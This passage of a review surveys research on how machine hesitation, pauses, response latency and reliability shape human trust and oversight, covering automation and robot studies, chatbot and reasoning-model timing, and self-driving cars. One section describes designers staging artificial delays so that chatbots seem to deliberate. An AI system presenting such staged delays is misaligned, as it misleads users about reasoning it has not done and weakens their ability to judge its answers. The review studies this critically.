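*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a thesis, compares errors that people might be able to detect with errors they couldn't. Participants decided whether to close a school after reading an automated snowfall forecast that was 70% or 90% reliable. In one experiment, with 208 people, errors occurred because weather is hard to predict. In the other, with 163, they occurred because the algorithm had miscalculated, which participants could detect if they also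 saw the raw data. Short had suggested that people might forgive errors caused by unpredictable weather more readily, but overall trust was high in both experiments. The comparison is indirect because each experiment tested only one kind of error and had different participants.

### How trust moves after a fault

Lee and Moray modeled trust on each trial as depending on trust in the previous trial, the amount of milk pasteurized and whether the pump had a fault. Leaving out the milk, a simple version is:

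Tₙ = T\* + φ(Tₙ₋₁ − T\*) − bFₙ

Tₙ is trust on trial n, T\* is the level it settles at without faults, and φ is the share of any shortfall below T\* that carries over to the next trial. Fₙ is 1 if there is a fault and 0 if there isn't, and b is the immediate drop in trust caused by a fault. Between faults, this is the lag equation from the first section applied one trial at a time, with φ = e^(−1/τ).

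Suppose trust normally sits at 8 out of 10, a fault lowers it by one point, and φ is 0.8. A single fault immediately drops trust to 7, and over the next three trials it climbs to 7.2, 7.36 and 7.49. Recovery slows as it goes on, so trust regains about half the loss in three trials but takes about ten to regain nine-tenths.

If the fault recurs on every trial, the losses accumulate, because each one arrives before trust has recovered from the last. Trust falls to 7, then 6.2, then 5.6, and eventually approaches 3. The average loss over a long period is:

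average loss = f × b / (1 − φ)

where f is the share of trials with a fault. With these numbers, and if people treated wavering as a fault, a car that wavered at one junction in 20 would cost its passenger a quarter of a point of trust on average. One that wavered at every third junction would cost 1.7 points.

Real operators differ from this simple model in two ways. When a fault is permanent, their trust stops falling once they understand the fault and learn to work around it, so b would have to shrink in the model. Their trust may also fail to recover fully after the machine improves. Lee and See suggest this could happen because an operator who has taken over the pump manually can no longer see how well the automatic controller would have done. Similarly, a driver who takes over at every hesitation never finds out how many of those hesitations would have ended well.

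John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, got a good fit between this kind of model and people's reliance by combining trust with operators' confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases. Someone who is confident in their driving may therefore take over after a pause that a nervous driver would sit through, even if both trust the car equally.

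How much a fault lowers trust also depends on the outcome. Yang and colleagues had 75 people try to recognize pictures they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 40 trials. Wrong advice lowered trust more than right advice raised it, and it lowered trust further when the participant failed to catch the mistake and gave a wrong final answer. Right advice raised trust more when the participant's own first answer had been wrong.

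Distrust can also spread within a machine. In the pasteurizer, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in others that worked independently. But Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component. The pump and heater are visibly separate parts of the plant, whereas a passenger in a self-driving car sees something more like a single driver. So hesitation at junctions might well lower the passenger's trust in the car's lane-keeping, though the pasteurizer experiments can't show whether it does.

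### Variable reliability and complacency

Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. John Lee likewise found in his dissertation that operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it. Operators who lose some trust in a machine because it is unpredictable might therefore give it more of the monitoring it needs.

Parasuraman, a psychologist who studied cockpit automation, and colleagues tested a related idea about complacency, which here means not checking a machine because one assumes that all is well. They reasoned that people who see a machine perform at the same level for a long time form a fixed opinion of it too early and stop checking it. They expected people to stay more alert if the machine's reliability kept changing.

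In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues asked 24 adults to run a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a target centered with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the automation caught one, a red light came on and the system corrected it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

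For half the participants, the automation caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, its reliability alternated between those two levels. The groups did about equally well in the first block, but the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the automation missed in every later block. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved but did not reach the other group's level.

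Within the constant group, people whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block were no better at catching those malfunctions than people whose automation missed two.

The people who caught more malfunctions did not perform significantly worse at steering or managing fuel, and they responded just as quickly. These results don't fit very well with an alternative to complacency that Lee and See mention, which is that checking infrequently can be a sensible way to leave more time for other work.

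*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in total. Participants caught fewer automation failures when reliability was constant than when it varied, a difference that appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently in both conditions, so this kind of complacency seems to require competing tasks. Lee and See report that later studies found the same pattern with experienced pilots and with rarer faults.

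Unlike in the pasteurizer study, "variable" here means that the automation's success rate changed every ten minutes. The automation didn't hesitate or oscillate, and it gave no sign when it missed something. The 1992 experiment also reported no trust ratings, so it can't show that distrust kept people watching, although the link Muir and Moray found between trust and monitoring makes this plausible.

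Even if unpredictability keeps people alert, it is an inefficient way to do so because the automation misses more malfunctions. With alternating reliability, the automation caught an average of 11.5 malfunctions out of 16, so a person who caught 80% of the remaining 4.5 would bring the total to 15.1. If the automation consistently caught 14, a person would need to catch only 55% of the other two to reach the same total. Automation that consistently caught 99% would exceed that total without human monitoring.

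This calculation leaves out complete breakdowns, when the person has to do the work alone. In the 1992 experiment, variable reliability gave the person and machine together the greatest advantage after the automation had shut down. The average number of faults caught is not enough to judge an overseer whose main job is to deal with rare breakdowns.

Wavering that signals a likely error could help overseers more than general unpredictability, because it would show them when to check. The people in these flight simulations had no such cue, so they had to check all the time. Lee and See describe another way to keep people attentive without making the machine erratic. In a similar simulation, the system handed the monitoring task back to participants for ten minutes. Afterwards, they were substantially better at catching the automation's failures.

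## What people infer from pauses and hesitant movements

A pause can show an overseer when to check a machine, but only if the overseer takes it as a sign of a possible mistake. People also take pauses as signs of effort, reluctance or politeness, depending on what they think the machine is doing and how hard the task should be for it. In most experiments on this, researchers staged pauses that were unrelated to how well the machine was doing. These experiments can show what people infer from a pause, but not whether they would be right about a pause that wasn't staged.

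### Pauses in a robot arm's movement

In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018), Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed people a robot arm carrying a cup from a table to a handover point. The arm always took the same path, but it moved quickly or slowly, changed speed on the way, or stopped and started again. When 61 participants described the robot in their own words, many of the words concerned doubt. Some, such as "deliberate", suggested an able robot taking care, while others, such as "hesitant", suggested one that lacked both confidence and ability. The researchers found it difficult to draw an exact line between the two groups.

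In the next experiment, 40 people rated four of the timings. A stop made the arm seem less competent, less confident and less natural. Higher speed made it seem more confident but hardly more competent. Another 40 people rated changes in speed and preferred an arm that started fast and then slowed down. They often commented that it was slowing to hand over the object smoothly, so a change of speed may do little harm if people can see a reason for it.

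Participants said the pauses made the arm look as if it was planning, or trying to locate something. Zhou and colleagues turned this into a model, in which observers assume that a robot chooses its timing to keep a cost low:

C = k × duration + 1 / final precision

Precision is the inverse of the variance in the robot's estimate of its surroundings, and k sets how much time matters. The robot takes readings as it moves, and they are more precise when it slows down or stops. Observers expect a timing with cost C with probability proportional to e^(−λC), where λ sets how consistently the robot picks low-cost timings. They then use Bayes' rule to infer from the timing how much the robot knew at the start.

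Suppose a well-informed robot starts with a precision of 1 and a poorly informed one with 0.5, and a stop adds 0.5 to either. The stop cuts the second term of the cost from 1 to 0.67 for the well-informed robot and from 2 to 1 for the poorly informed one. If the lost time adds 0.6 to the cost, stopping lowers the total only for the poorly informed robot. With λ at 3, an observer expects the well-informed robot to stop 31% of the time and the poorly informed one 77%. If the observer thought the two equally likely beforehand, seeing a stop lowers their estimate of the chance that the robot is well informed from 50% to 29%.

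The model's output correlated at 0.86 with people's average ratings of confidence, compared with about 0.3 when the researchers fitted the model to random data. This is modest support, because the model has three adjustable parameters and there were only eight timings.

The inference depends on the ratio of 77% to 31%, much as the rule for overriding a system depends on how much more often it wavers when it is wrong than when it is right. Observers assume this ratio without having measured it. In the experiment, the true ratio was 1 because the researchers set the timings in advance, regardless of what information the robot had.

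People who see a robot as a pupil may also judge from the same movements how eager it is to learn. In *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions*, 167 people imagined that they had taught a robot the task it was practicing. Its speed, pauses and gaze affected how confident and how eager to learn it seemed.

### Refusal and courtesy

In conversation, a hesitation often means no. Someone who answers an invitation with "um, I'll tell you later" will probably not come. Chen and Yao (2025), in *To 'errr' is robot*, tested whether people interpret a robot's hesitations the same way. In their first experiment, 63 participants watched videos of a humanoid robot answering a person's requests and questions, either fluently or with hesitations. In a memory test, participants were significantly more likely to treat the hesitant replies as refusals. Another 59 people listened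 to the same conversations as exchanges between two humans, and Chen and Yao found no difference in the size of the bias toward refusal.

The hesitations were scripted, and the participants watched requests rather than making their own. Still, the result suggests that when a slow connection makes a voice assistant's speech stall, users could believe it had turned them down. Asking them about the assistant's competence would not reveal that they had misunderstood what it was going to do.

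When a person and a robot reach for the same object, hesitation can signal a willingness to let the other go first. In *What should a robot do?*, Moon (2012) recorded how people's arms move when they hesitate and programmed a robot to reproduce the typical pattern of acceleration. People recognized the movement as hesitation, both when watching the robot and when sharing a task with it. But the hesitations did not significantly change people's view of the robot or how well they worked with it, compared with the abrupt stops typical of industrial robots.

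Moon's robot hesitated to avoid a collision, so its gesture reflected a real conflict over space. An overseer who took the gesture as a sign that the robot had chosen the wrong object would be mistaken. Moon, Hashmi and colleagues (2021) later designed hesitations that let a robot negotiate over who goes first, and reported positive results compared with a robot that simply stops.

### Shaky movement as a warning

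The way a robot moves could also warn people that it is bad at its task. In *A Shaky Foundation for Trust*, Van den Brule (2010) had people do a decision task in virtual reality with a robot that performed well or badly and moved smoothly or shakily. If the two effects added up, people would trust the smooth, capable robot most and the shaky, incapable one least. Alternatively, people might trust a robot more when its style matched its performance, because a robot that moves smoothly but performs badly may remind them of a con man.

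In Van den Brule's study, people generally trusted a robot more when it performed well, and they also trusted it more when its style matched its performance. Van den Brule concludes that a robot should show uncertainty when it can't do a task satisfactorily.

It is less clear that the warning helped anyone. The match between style and performance also affected people's reaction times, the distance they kept from the robot and how fast they moved, but these measures don't show whether people avoided more of the robot's mistakes. If shaking raises trust in a robot that performs badly, that is not obviously good either. By Lee and See's standard, people should have little trust in such a robot to do the task, but they could reasonably trust the shaking as a signal. A general trust score combines these two kinds of trust. A stronger test would let people step in after a warning, then count how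 many of the robot's mistakes they prevented.

### Slow predictions

People tend to think better of a human colleague's prediction if it took a long time, and slightly worse of a computer's. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 people in total. In one, 486 participants read sales predictions that a colleague or a statistical algorithm had supposedly made either "immediately" or "after a long pause", or in similar words. They rated the accuracy of the predictions from 1 to 7, with these averages:

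| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

About four in five participants thought that predicting sales was hard for a human, and about as many thought it was easy for an algorithm. They believed that slower predictions had taken more effort in both cases, but this perceived effort made predictions seem more accurate only when they came from humans. It therefore doesn't explain the small penalty for slow algorithms. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug.

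Two smaller studies, with 100 people each, varied the difficulty of the task directly. Participants learned that the predictor had either 9–10 useful pieces of information or only 1–2. They judged slow predictions more accurate than fast ones when the task was hard. When it was easy, they didn't judge slow predictions more accurate, and in one study they judged them less accurate.

Participants also favored fast predictions when money was at stake. In the last study, 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, each with a response time of about 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. They picked three predictions and earned five pence for each one that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their choices. The share was higher among Americans, who knew the league less well, than among British participants (67.6% versus 59.3%).

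The researchers had assigned the response times at random, so a fast prediction was no more likely to be right than a slow one. Relying on response time is harmless when two predictions are otherwise equally good, but it is a mistake if it leads a person to pass over a match with a clear favorite.

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found that slowing an algorithm's responses made people better at judging its accuracy. This could be consistent with lower trust in slow algorithms, because someone can trust an algorithm less and still be better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. The experiment was based on the idea that waiting gives users time to reflect. If that explains the result, an artificial delay could help people even though it carries no information about the answer.

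### Waiting for a chatbot

Chatbot users seem to think somewhat better of answers they have to wait for, at least in the laboratory. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used GPT-4o for writing tasks or advice. The software held back the first word of each answer for 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers as less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11). They also found them more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Neither trust ratings nor the number of prompts people sent differed significantly.

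When the software deliberately held back text, 140 participants noticed a delay. Of these, 31% took it to mean that the system was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem such as a poor connection.

Efendić's account, that people judge a machine more favorably for being slow on hard tasks, could explain why these results differ from those for sales predictions. People may find it more plausible that a computer needs time to give advice on a friend's career than to predict sales. But Tan and colleagues did not measure how difficult participants thought the tasks were.

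A much larger study, however, *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), found that slower answers won no more often in ordinary use. It analyzed votes from 324,029 conversations on a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Heavy traffic, which was unrelated to the question, sometimes slowed the answers. The estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points in how often an answer won when the wait doubled. Doubling the wait did make visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question.

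How an answer appeared on the screen mattered far more. The website randomly replaced some newly generated answers, which appeared word by word, with stored ones from the same model, which appeared all at once. Across 265 texts that visitors saw in both forms, the same text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect.

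One possible reason is the "labor illusion", the tendency to value a service more when the work behind it is visible. Another is that gradually appearing text is easier to follow. The votes don't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case something irrelevant to the content affected how people judged it.

Some chatbots also display text about their "thinking" while the user waits. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), people got help with personal problems from a chatbot that showed such text for five seconds before replying. People found the chatbot warm and empathic when the text stressed emotional support, and competent and trustworthy when it stressed expertise. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice in every condition. The displays stated good intentions but did not show how the chatbot had arrived at its advice, so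 they did not help users spot a bad suggestion.

### Thinking time in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, so the wait for an answer partly reflects work on the question. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared the length of these traces with the time people took on the same puzzles. The rank correlations for five reasoning models were between 0.16 and 0.30, which means the models had only a weak tendency to write more on puzzles that took people longer.

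Long traces are also more common when the answer is wrong. *U-Space* (2026) found that, on four sets of questions, the median trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, although the lengths overlapped a great deal. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared answers to the same question from ten models and found that longer reasoning was still associated with lower accuracy. The share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning predicted errors better than length did.

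A user may take a long wait as a sign of a good answer when it may be a sign of a worse one. Switching to a mode that reasons for longer can improve a model's answers on average, but an unusually long trace within that mode suggests that the model is having trouble. Extra reasoning doesn't always help, either. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), one model that reasoned for longer about factual questions attempted more answers and made up more of them. In one trace, it began with doubts and grew more confident without finding the fact it needed.

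How strongly a long wait signals a wrong answer also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to a set of mathematics problems by length. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, peaked at 93% among answers of below-average length and was 44% in the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still right 84% of the time in its longest tenth. Someone who could solve 80% of the problems that drew each model's longest answers would do better to override DeepSeek-R1 on those problems, but not Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

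The length of a model's reasoning trace also becomes a weaker signal of correctness when the subject changes. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length alone distinguished the right answer from the wrong one in 84% to 93% of pairs on one set of mathematics problems. On a different kind of question, that accuracy fell by 8 to 22 percentage points in all eight models. Users have even less information because they see response time instead of trace length, and a busy server also increases response time.

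### How staged pauses weaken real ones

Designers have a reason to add delays if users think slow answers are more thoughtful. Tan told Washington Square News (2026) that designers who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow". Tan and colleagues suggest that writing assistants might deliberately pace their replies, but warn of "performative deliberation", in which timing that resembles thought leads users to credit a system with reasoning it hasn't done. They recommend telling users about the pacing or letting them control it.

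Staged pauses can also make real ones useless. In the worked example of when to override, the system wavered in 40% of wrong cases and 10% of right ones, and the ratio of the two had to be above 2.25. Suppose a designer adds pauses at random to a share s of the cases in which the system would otherwise have been steady. If users can't tell the two kinds of pause apart, the ratio becomes:

(0.4 + 0.6s) / (0.1 + 0.9s)

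The ratio drops below 2.25 once s passes about 12%, and is only 1.3 when s is 50%. Below 2.25, a user who overrides the system at every pause does worse than one who ignores every pause. Holding every answer back until a fixed time has passed would also remove the signal, because an answer that took one second to start would look the same as one that took eight.

Users may not easily discover that a pause means nothing. In another of Efendić's studies, 236 people rated 12 football predictions from an algorithm that was either always fast or always slow. They rated the slow version 0.44 points lower than the fast one on the first prediction and 0.78 points lower on the last. None of the matches had been played yet, so the gap grew before anyone could see the slow algorithm make a mistake.

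## Stop-start driving: passengers, safety drivers and other road users

A person in or near a self-driving car has much more at stake than the people who picked football predictions by response time, who could lose only a few pence. When the car pauses, that person may have only a second or two to work out why. Someone supervising the car must decide whether to take over, and someone at the curb must decide whether to cross. Most research on how automated cars should drive has looked at the person inside, often by asking how comfortable the ride was.

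### Jerk, caution and indecision

Passengers who call a car hesitant may be objecting to a rough ride, to too much caution or to real indecision. Studies of driving style often mix these up, although they have different implications for trust.

A ride feels rough largely because of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes:

j = da/dt

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, measured in meters per second cubed (m/s³). *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024) cites 0.53 m/s³ as the average threshold at which people notice jerk. A cautious car brakes early, keeps its speed down or waits for a larger gap than most drivers would, whereas an indecisive car switches between going and stopping although nothing relevant on the road has changed. The table shows how three hypothetical cars might handle the same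 junction.

| | Highest jerk | Time spent at the junction | Switches between going and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough car | 3 m/s³ | 2 seconds | 1 |
| Cautious car | 0.5 m/s³ | 8 seconds | 1 |
| Indecisive car | 0.5 m/s³ | 8 seconds | 3 |

A car can switch back and forth between accelerating and braking without jolting its passengers. If its software limits jerk to 0.6 m/s³, it takes 3.3 seconds to go from accelerating gently at 1 m/s² to braking gently at the same rate. It could make three such switches in ten seconds, and a passenger who was reading might hardly notice.

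Indecision is the best sign that a car is close to a threshold between two choices. Jerk depends largely on how the car carries out a decision, right or wrong. Caution can be a fixed setting that slows the car as much at easy junctions as at hard ones, so a passenger learns little from it about where the car is likely to make a mistake.

### Hesitant and aggressive driving in simulators

*Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator study in which 13 drivers supervised an automated car on three drives along the same route. On the smooth drive nothing unusual happened. On the hesitant drive the car stopped for too long, crept forward and braked too early. On the aggressive drive it accelerated hard, overshot corners and hit the curb. The researchers tracked participants' eye movements, recorded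 their brain activity with EEG and asked them to rate their trust after each drive.

This work mainly presents a framework for measuring trust, but it also includes results. Compared with the smooth drive, trust fell significantly after the aggressive drive but not after the hesitant one (p = 0.77). Ratings of the car's competence fell by 1.42 points after the aggressive drive and 0.50 after the hesitant one, while discomfort rose by 1.85 and 0.27, respectively.

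This result doesn't show that hesitation is harmless, because an experiment with 13 people could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust. Everyone also experienced the smooth drive first, so if trust grows with familiarity, that growth could have hidden a small loss caused by hesitation. The aggressive car hit a curb while the hesitant one broke no safety rule, so the comparison between them is partly between a car that makes errors and one that doesn't.

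The eye movements are harder to interpret. Participants fixed their gaze on one spot for more than 0.4 seconds about 201 times during the hesitant drive and 115 times during the smooth one. Li and colleagues suggest that this may reflect lower trust in the consistency of the car's decisions. But these are whole-drive totals, and a car that keeps stopping takes longer to cover the same route, which could explain some of the difference. The average long fixation lasted almost the same time on both drives, 1.14 and 1.16 seconds. If the hesitant car made people watch the road more closely while their trust stayed about the same, that would be a good outcome for a supervising driver.

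In another simulator experiment, a fully automated car drove through junctions in a conservative, moderate or aggressive style, and participants pressed the accelerator or brake when they were dissatisfied. They pressed the accelerator more often and harder when the car drove conservatively, and the brake more often and harder when it drove aggressively. The difference between the car's style and a participant's own affected how often they pressed the brake, but had little effect on how hard they pressed it.

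The researchers treated both kinds of press as signs of distrust, but someone who presses the accelerator may only be impatient. A later experiment with the same three styles gives some reason to separate the two. Over six error-free drives, 24 people used disconnected pedals to indicate when the car was going too fast or too slowly. The car waited about two seconds at stop signs in its conservative style and about a fifth of a second in its aggressive style. On the last drive, it failed to brake for a stop sign.

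The analysis covered 23 of these drivers. Eighteen braked before the stop line, and the other five braked too late or not at all. Among the eight people a statistical model placed in a slower group, those who had spent more time pressing the brake on earlier drives reacted sooner to the failure. Time on the accelerator did not predict how quickly anyone reacted. Eight people are too few to be conclusive, but the result makes sense, because a driver can find a car too slow and still trust it to stop. The Tesla driver who tapped the accelerator whenever the car crept may have felt the same way.

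### Creeping at junctions

In *Driving Style*, Oliveira, Proctor and colleagues (2019) studied hesitation in real vehicles. They invited 43 employees of a car manufacturer, mostly administrative staff, to ride in small driverless pods around a warehouse laid out like a town center, with partitions that often hid the other traffic. The researchers scripted some pods to slow at every junction and creep out, as if looking around the corner. They scripted the others to drive straight through if the junction was clear and stop well in advance if it wasn't, as if the vehicles were communicating.

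Each person took four trips of about four minutes in one kind of pod. After each trip they rated their trust on a scale from 12 to 84, with these averages:

| | Creeping pod | Unhesitating pod |
|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | 59.3 | 63.2 |
| Trip 2 | 59.6 | 66.3 |
| Trip 3 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Trip 4 | 67.2 | 69.4 |

The unhesitating pod scored 3.8 points higher for trust on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). The study had only about a 25% chance of detecting a difference of that size, so creeping may well reduce trust a little. Trust rose by seven points between the first and last trips, more than the gap between the two kinds of pod. The pods had no accidents, so the passengers had good reason to relax but no chance to learn where a pod might fail.

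In interviews, some passengers approved of the pod creeping forward because they thought it helped the pod see. One said that it "noses out a little bit so it can actually see what it's doing". Another thought that a machine with sensors on every side should know "whether it was safe or not, and not need to edge out". Both views are reasonable, because creeping helps if the car's sensors can't see past a wall, but wastes time if they can or if the vehicles share their positions. A passenger who doesn't know what the sensors can detect can't tell whether the creeping helps.

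Some passengers in each kind of pod were unsure why it behaved as it did. One was puzzled that a pod had stopped before the other vehicle appeared, with no light or signal to explain why. Even a correct stop can confuse passengers who can't see the reason for it. Passengers also complained about sharp turns, more often in the unhesitating pod. The pods therefore differed in smoothness as well as hesitation, and the unhesitating pod might have scored even higher on trust with gentler steering.

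### Braking in stages

A car can slow in two stages without hesitating. Horn and colleagues drove 36 people around a closed test track in an automated Volkswagen Golf that braked in three ways. In the one-step version, the car built up smoothly to a deceleration of 1 m/s². The two-step versions imitated a professional chauffeur, who tended to lift off the accelerator, let the car coast for about two seconds and then brake. One two-step version reached 1 m/s² and the other 1.5 m/s².

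Participants gave all three versions average comfort ratings above 6 out of 7, and the differences were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). In rankings, they put the gentler two-step version first significantly more often than the harder one, which some called "jerky" or "sporty". They had no significant preference between the gentler two-step and one-step versions. The second step of the gentler version began with a jerk of 0.3 m/s³. That is below the threshold for noticing jerk, so many passengers may have felt a single movement.

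These ratings measure comfort, not trust. There was no other traffic on the track, and the car always slowed for a curve or a sign that passengers could see. Under those conditions, people seem happy with a pause in the middle of braking. The experiment can't show how they would feel if a car braked, released the brakes and braked again at a junction for no reason they could see.

People also completed half of the drives while playing a game on a phone. They looked at the center of the road 7% of the time while playing, compared with 72% when they weren't. Their comfort ratings did not differ significantly, but they reported that the car's movements felt less intense while they played. A passenger can safely miss a gentle change of speed, but an overseer who is distracted in this way may miss wavering that would have warned them of a problem.

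Braking can also raise trust. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) reports interviews with Tesla users, who cited braking as a reason for both high and low trust. In eight of the ten instances of high trust, the car had responded to reasons that mattered to the driver, for example by stopping at a traffic light. Another driver recalled a car ahead braking hard: "I would have panic stopped and it stopped perfectly." A sudden stop can therefore add to trust if the driver sees what caused it.

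### Needless braking

Phantom braking is sudden, unexpected braking, typically because a car's sensors or software have misinterpreted the scene. It need not involve wavering, because the car may brake just once and firmly, but it leaves supervising drivers with a similar problem. After repeated needless braking, they may watch the car more closely or stop taking its braking seriously.

*Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust* (Chen and Liu, 2025) tested something close to this, with false alerts instead of false braking. Sixty people with no experience of self-driving cars supervised one in a simulator. Each drive lasted about 18 minutes and included 15 events. The system handled 93%, 80% or 60% of them correctly, so it made one, three or six errors. On some drives the errors were requests to take over when the road was clear, and on others they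 were failures to warn of an obstacle.

People trusted the system more when it gave false alarms than when it missed obstacles. After a false alarm, they were 0.14 seconds faster at the next takeover, but the difference was not significant. After a miss, they were 0.41 seconds slower, long enough to travel about eight meters at the simulated speed limit of 70 km/h. Trust recovered somewhat after correct warnings, but never to the level people had in the highly reliable system.

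People reacted more slowly after the car missed an obstacle. This is surprising because operators in the pasteurizer experiments monitored a machine more when they trusted it less, so a driver might be expected to react faster after a miss. Chen and Liu found that drivers remained skeptical of the alerts after several errors. They may have reacted more slowly because they began to check the road themselves before acting on a warning. That could be sensible with a poor warning system, but it delays the response when the warning is right.

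The results for false alarms may not carry over to phantom braking. A false alarm prompts the driver to take control, which keeps them involved and does little harm on an empty road. A car that brakes needlessly has already acted, and the driver behind may be too close to stop.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, also report higher trust in false-alarm events than in misses, among 30 people in a simulator. This is weak support because the paper contradicts itself about which kind of event involved a pedestrian. The researchers also sorted trials into the same two categories for a group whose system never made an error, so some of the difference in trust may come from whether there was a pedestrian at the junction rather than from the kind of mistake the system made.

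Needless braking is hard to eliminate because real hazards are rare. Suppose one junction in 1,000 has a hazard, and a car brakes for 99% of hazards but also at 1% of clear junctions. Over 100,000 junctions, it will brake for 99 real hazards and 999 false ones. About ten in eleven sudden stops will be needless, although the car makes the right choice at 99% of junctions. Someone who passes 40 junctions a day will have a needless stop every two or three days and a necessary one about every 25 days.

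A driver who pressed the accelerator at every such stop would be right 91% of the time, but this would still be the wrong policy if hitting something is more than about ten times as bad as stopping for nothing. Looking first works better, because clearly seeing an empty road is much stronger evidence than the car's record. But after ten needless stops in a row, a driver may press the accelerator without looking.

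### How halting cars confuse other people

The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a scene from the video study by Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen. A family of four stands at the curb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down. The two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. As the family begins to cross, the car starts to move, and they jump back onto the sidewalk. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

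The family took the car's slowing as an offer to let them cross, and they waved it on. A human driver would probably have gone. When the car stopped anyway, it seemed to them to be repeating the offer, and after 11 seconds they had good reason to think it would wait. They relied on the car when they stepped out, though they had never chosen to use it.

The video doesn't show why the car moved. Its software may have taken 11 seconds of standing still as a sign that the family wasn't going to cross, or a noisy estimate may have passed a threshold at a bad moment. The family couldn't have told these causes apart either. They could see only that the car had been still for 11 seconds, which didn't guarantee that it would stay still for the next five.

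People may be more likely to upload strange encounters to YouTube than dull ones, so the study is good evidence of how such encounters go wrong but not of how often they do. The footage is also at least three years old.

Brown (2024) explains in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that drivers combine small elements of their driving to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. Brown argues that driverless cars seem to stop dead by default when they encounter a problem. An engineer may see a stop as a way to avoid sending any signal until the software has a better estimate, but people nearby could take it to mean that the car is giving way, has detected something or has broken down.

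Hannah Pelikan, a Linköping University researcher who films self-driving shuttle buses, told Stockholm University that human interaction has no "time-out mode". Pelikan thinks that stopping isn't always safe and that a vehicle should be able to take the opportunity quickly when people make room for it. Motion planners that don't expect people to make room are also prone to the freezing robot problem.

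Wavering is especially disruptive because road users communicate mainly through movement. Oliveira and colleagues cite observations of hundreds of encounters between pedestrians and ordinary vehicles, in which people seldom used explicit signals and relied mostly on how the vehicle moved. They also cite research in which drivers felt more confident when they didn't have to cross an intersection first. If a self-driving car waits for such a driver to go, both can end up waiting.

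A simple model shows how much clear roles help. Two vehicles have stopped at a junction. In each second, one of them starts with probability p and the other with probability q. If both start, both stop and try again. The standoff ends when exactly one starts, which has this probability in any given second:

P(one starts) = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The chance that both start is pq. The table compares three cases.

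| | p | q | One starts, each second | Average time until one goes | Chance of a false start first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 2 seconds | 33% |
| Both very cautious | 0.1 | 0.1 | 18% | 5.6 seconds | 5% |
| Clear roles | 0.95 | 0.05 | 90% | 1.1 seconds | 5% |

When both drivers are very cautious, the chance that they start together before the standoff ends is about as low as with clear roles, but the standoff lasts five times as long. People behind them may honk or pull out. For roles to be clear, each driver must be able to predict the other. A car that moves off firmly raises its own p and gives the other driver a reason to lower q. If it then stops, the other driver can no longer use its movement to predict what it will do. If both then start, the standoff begins again.

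### How pedestrians rate different ways of stopping

For *What driving style makes pedestrians think a passing vehicle is driving automatically?* (2021), Bazilinskyy, Sakuma and de Winter asked 24 Nissan employees and interns to stand by a zebra crossing at a test site. A car approached at about 27 km/h and stopped in one of four ways: a safety driver braked by hand, or the software applied a fixed deceleration, braked abruptly over the last 15 meters, or slowed early to 7 km/h and then crawled to the line. At the rate the researchers give, the crawl would take about ten seconds.

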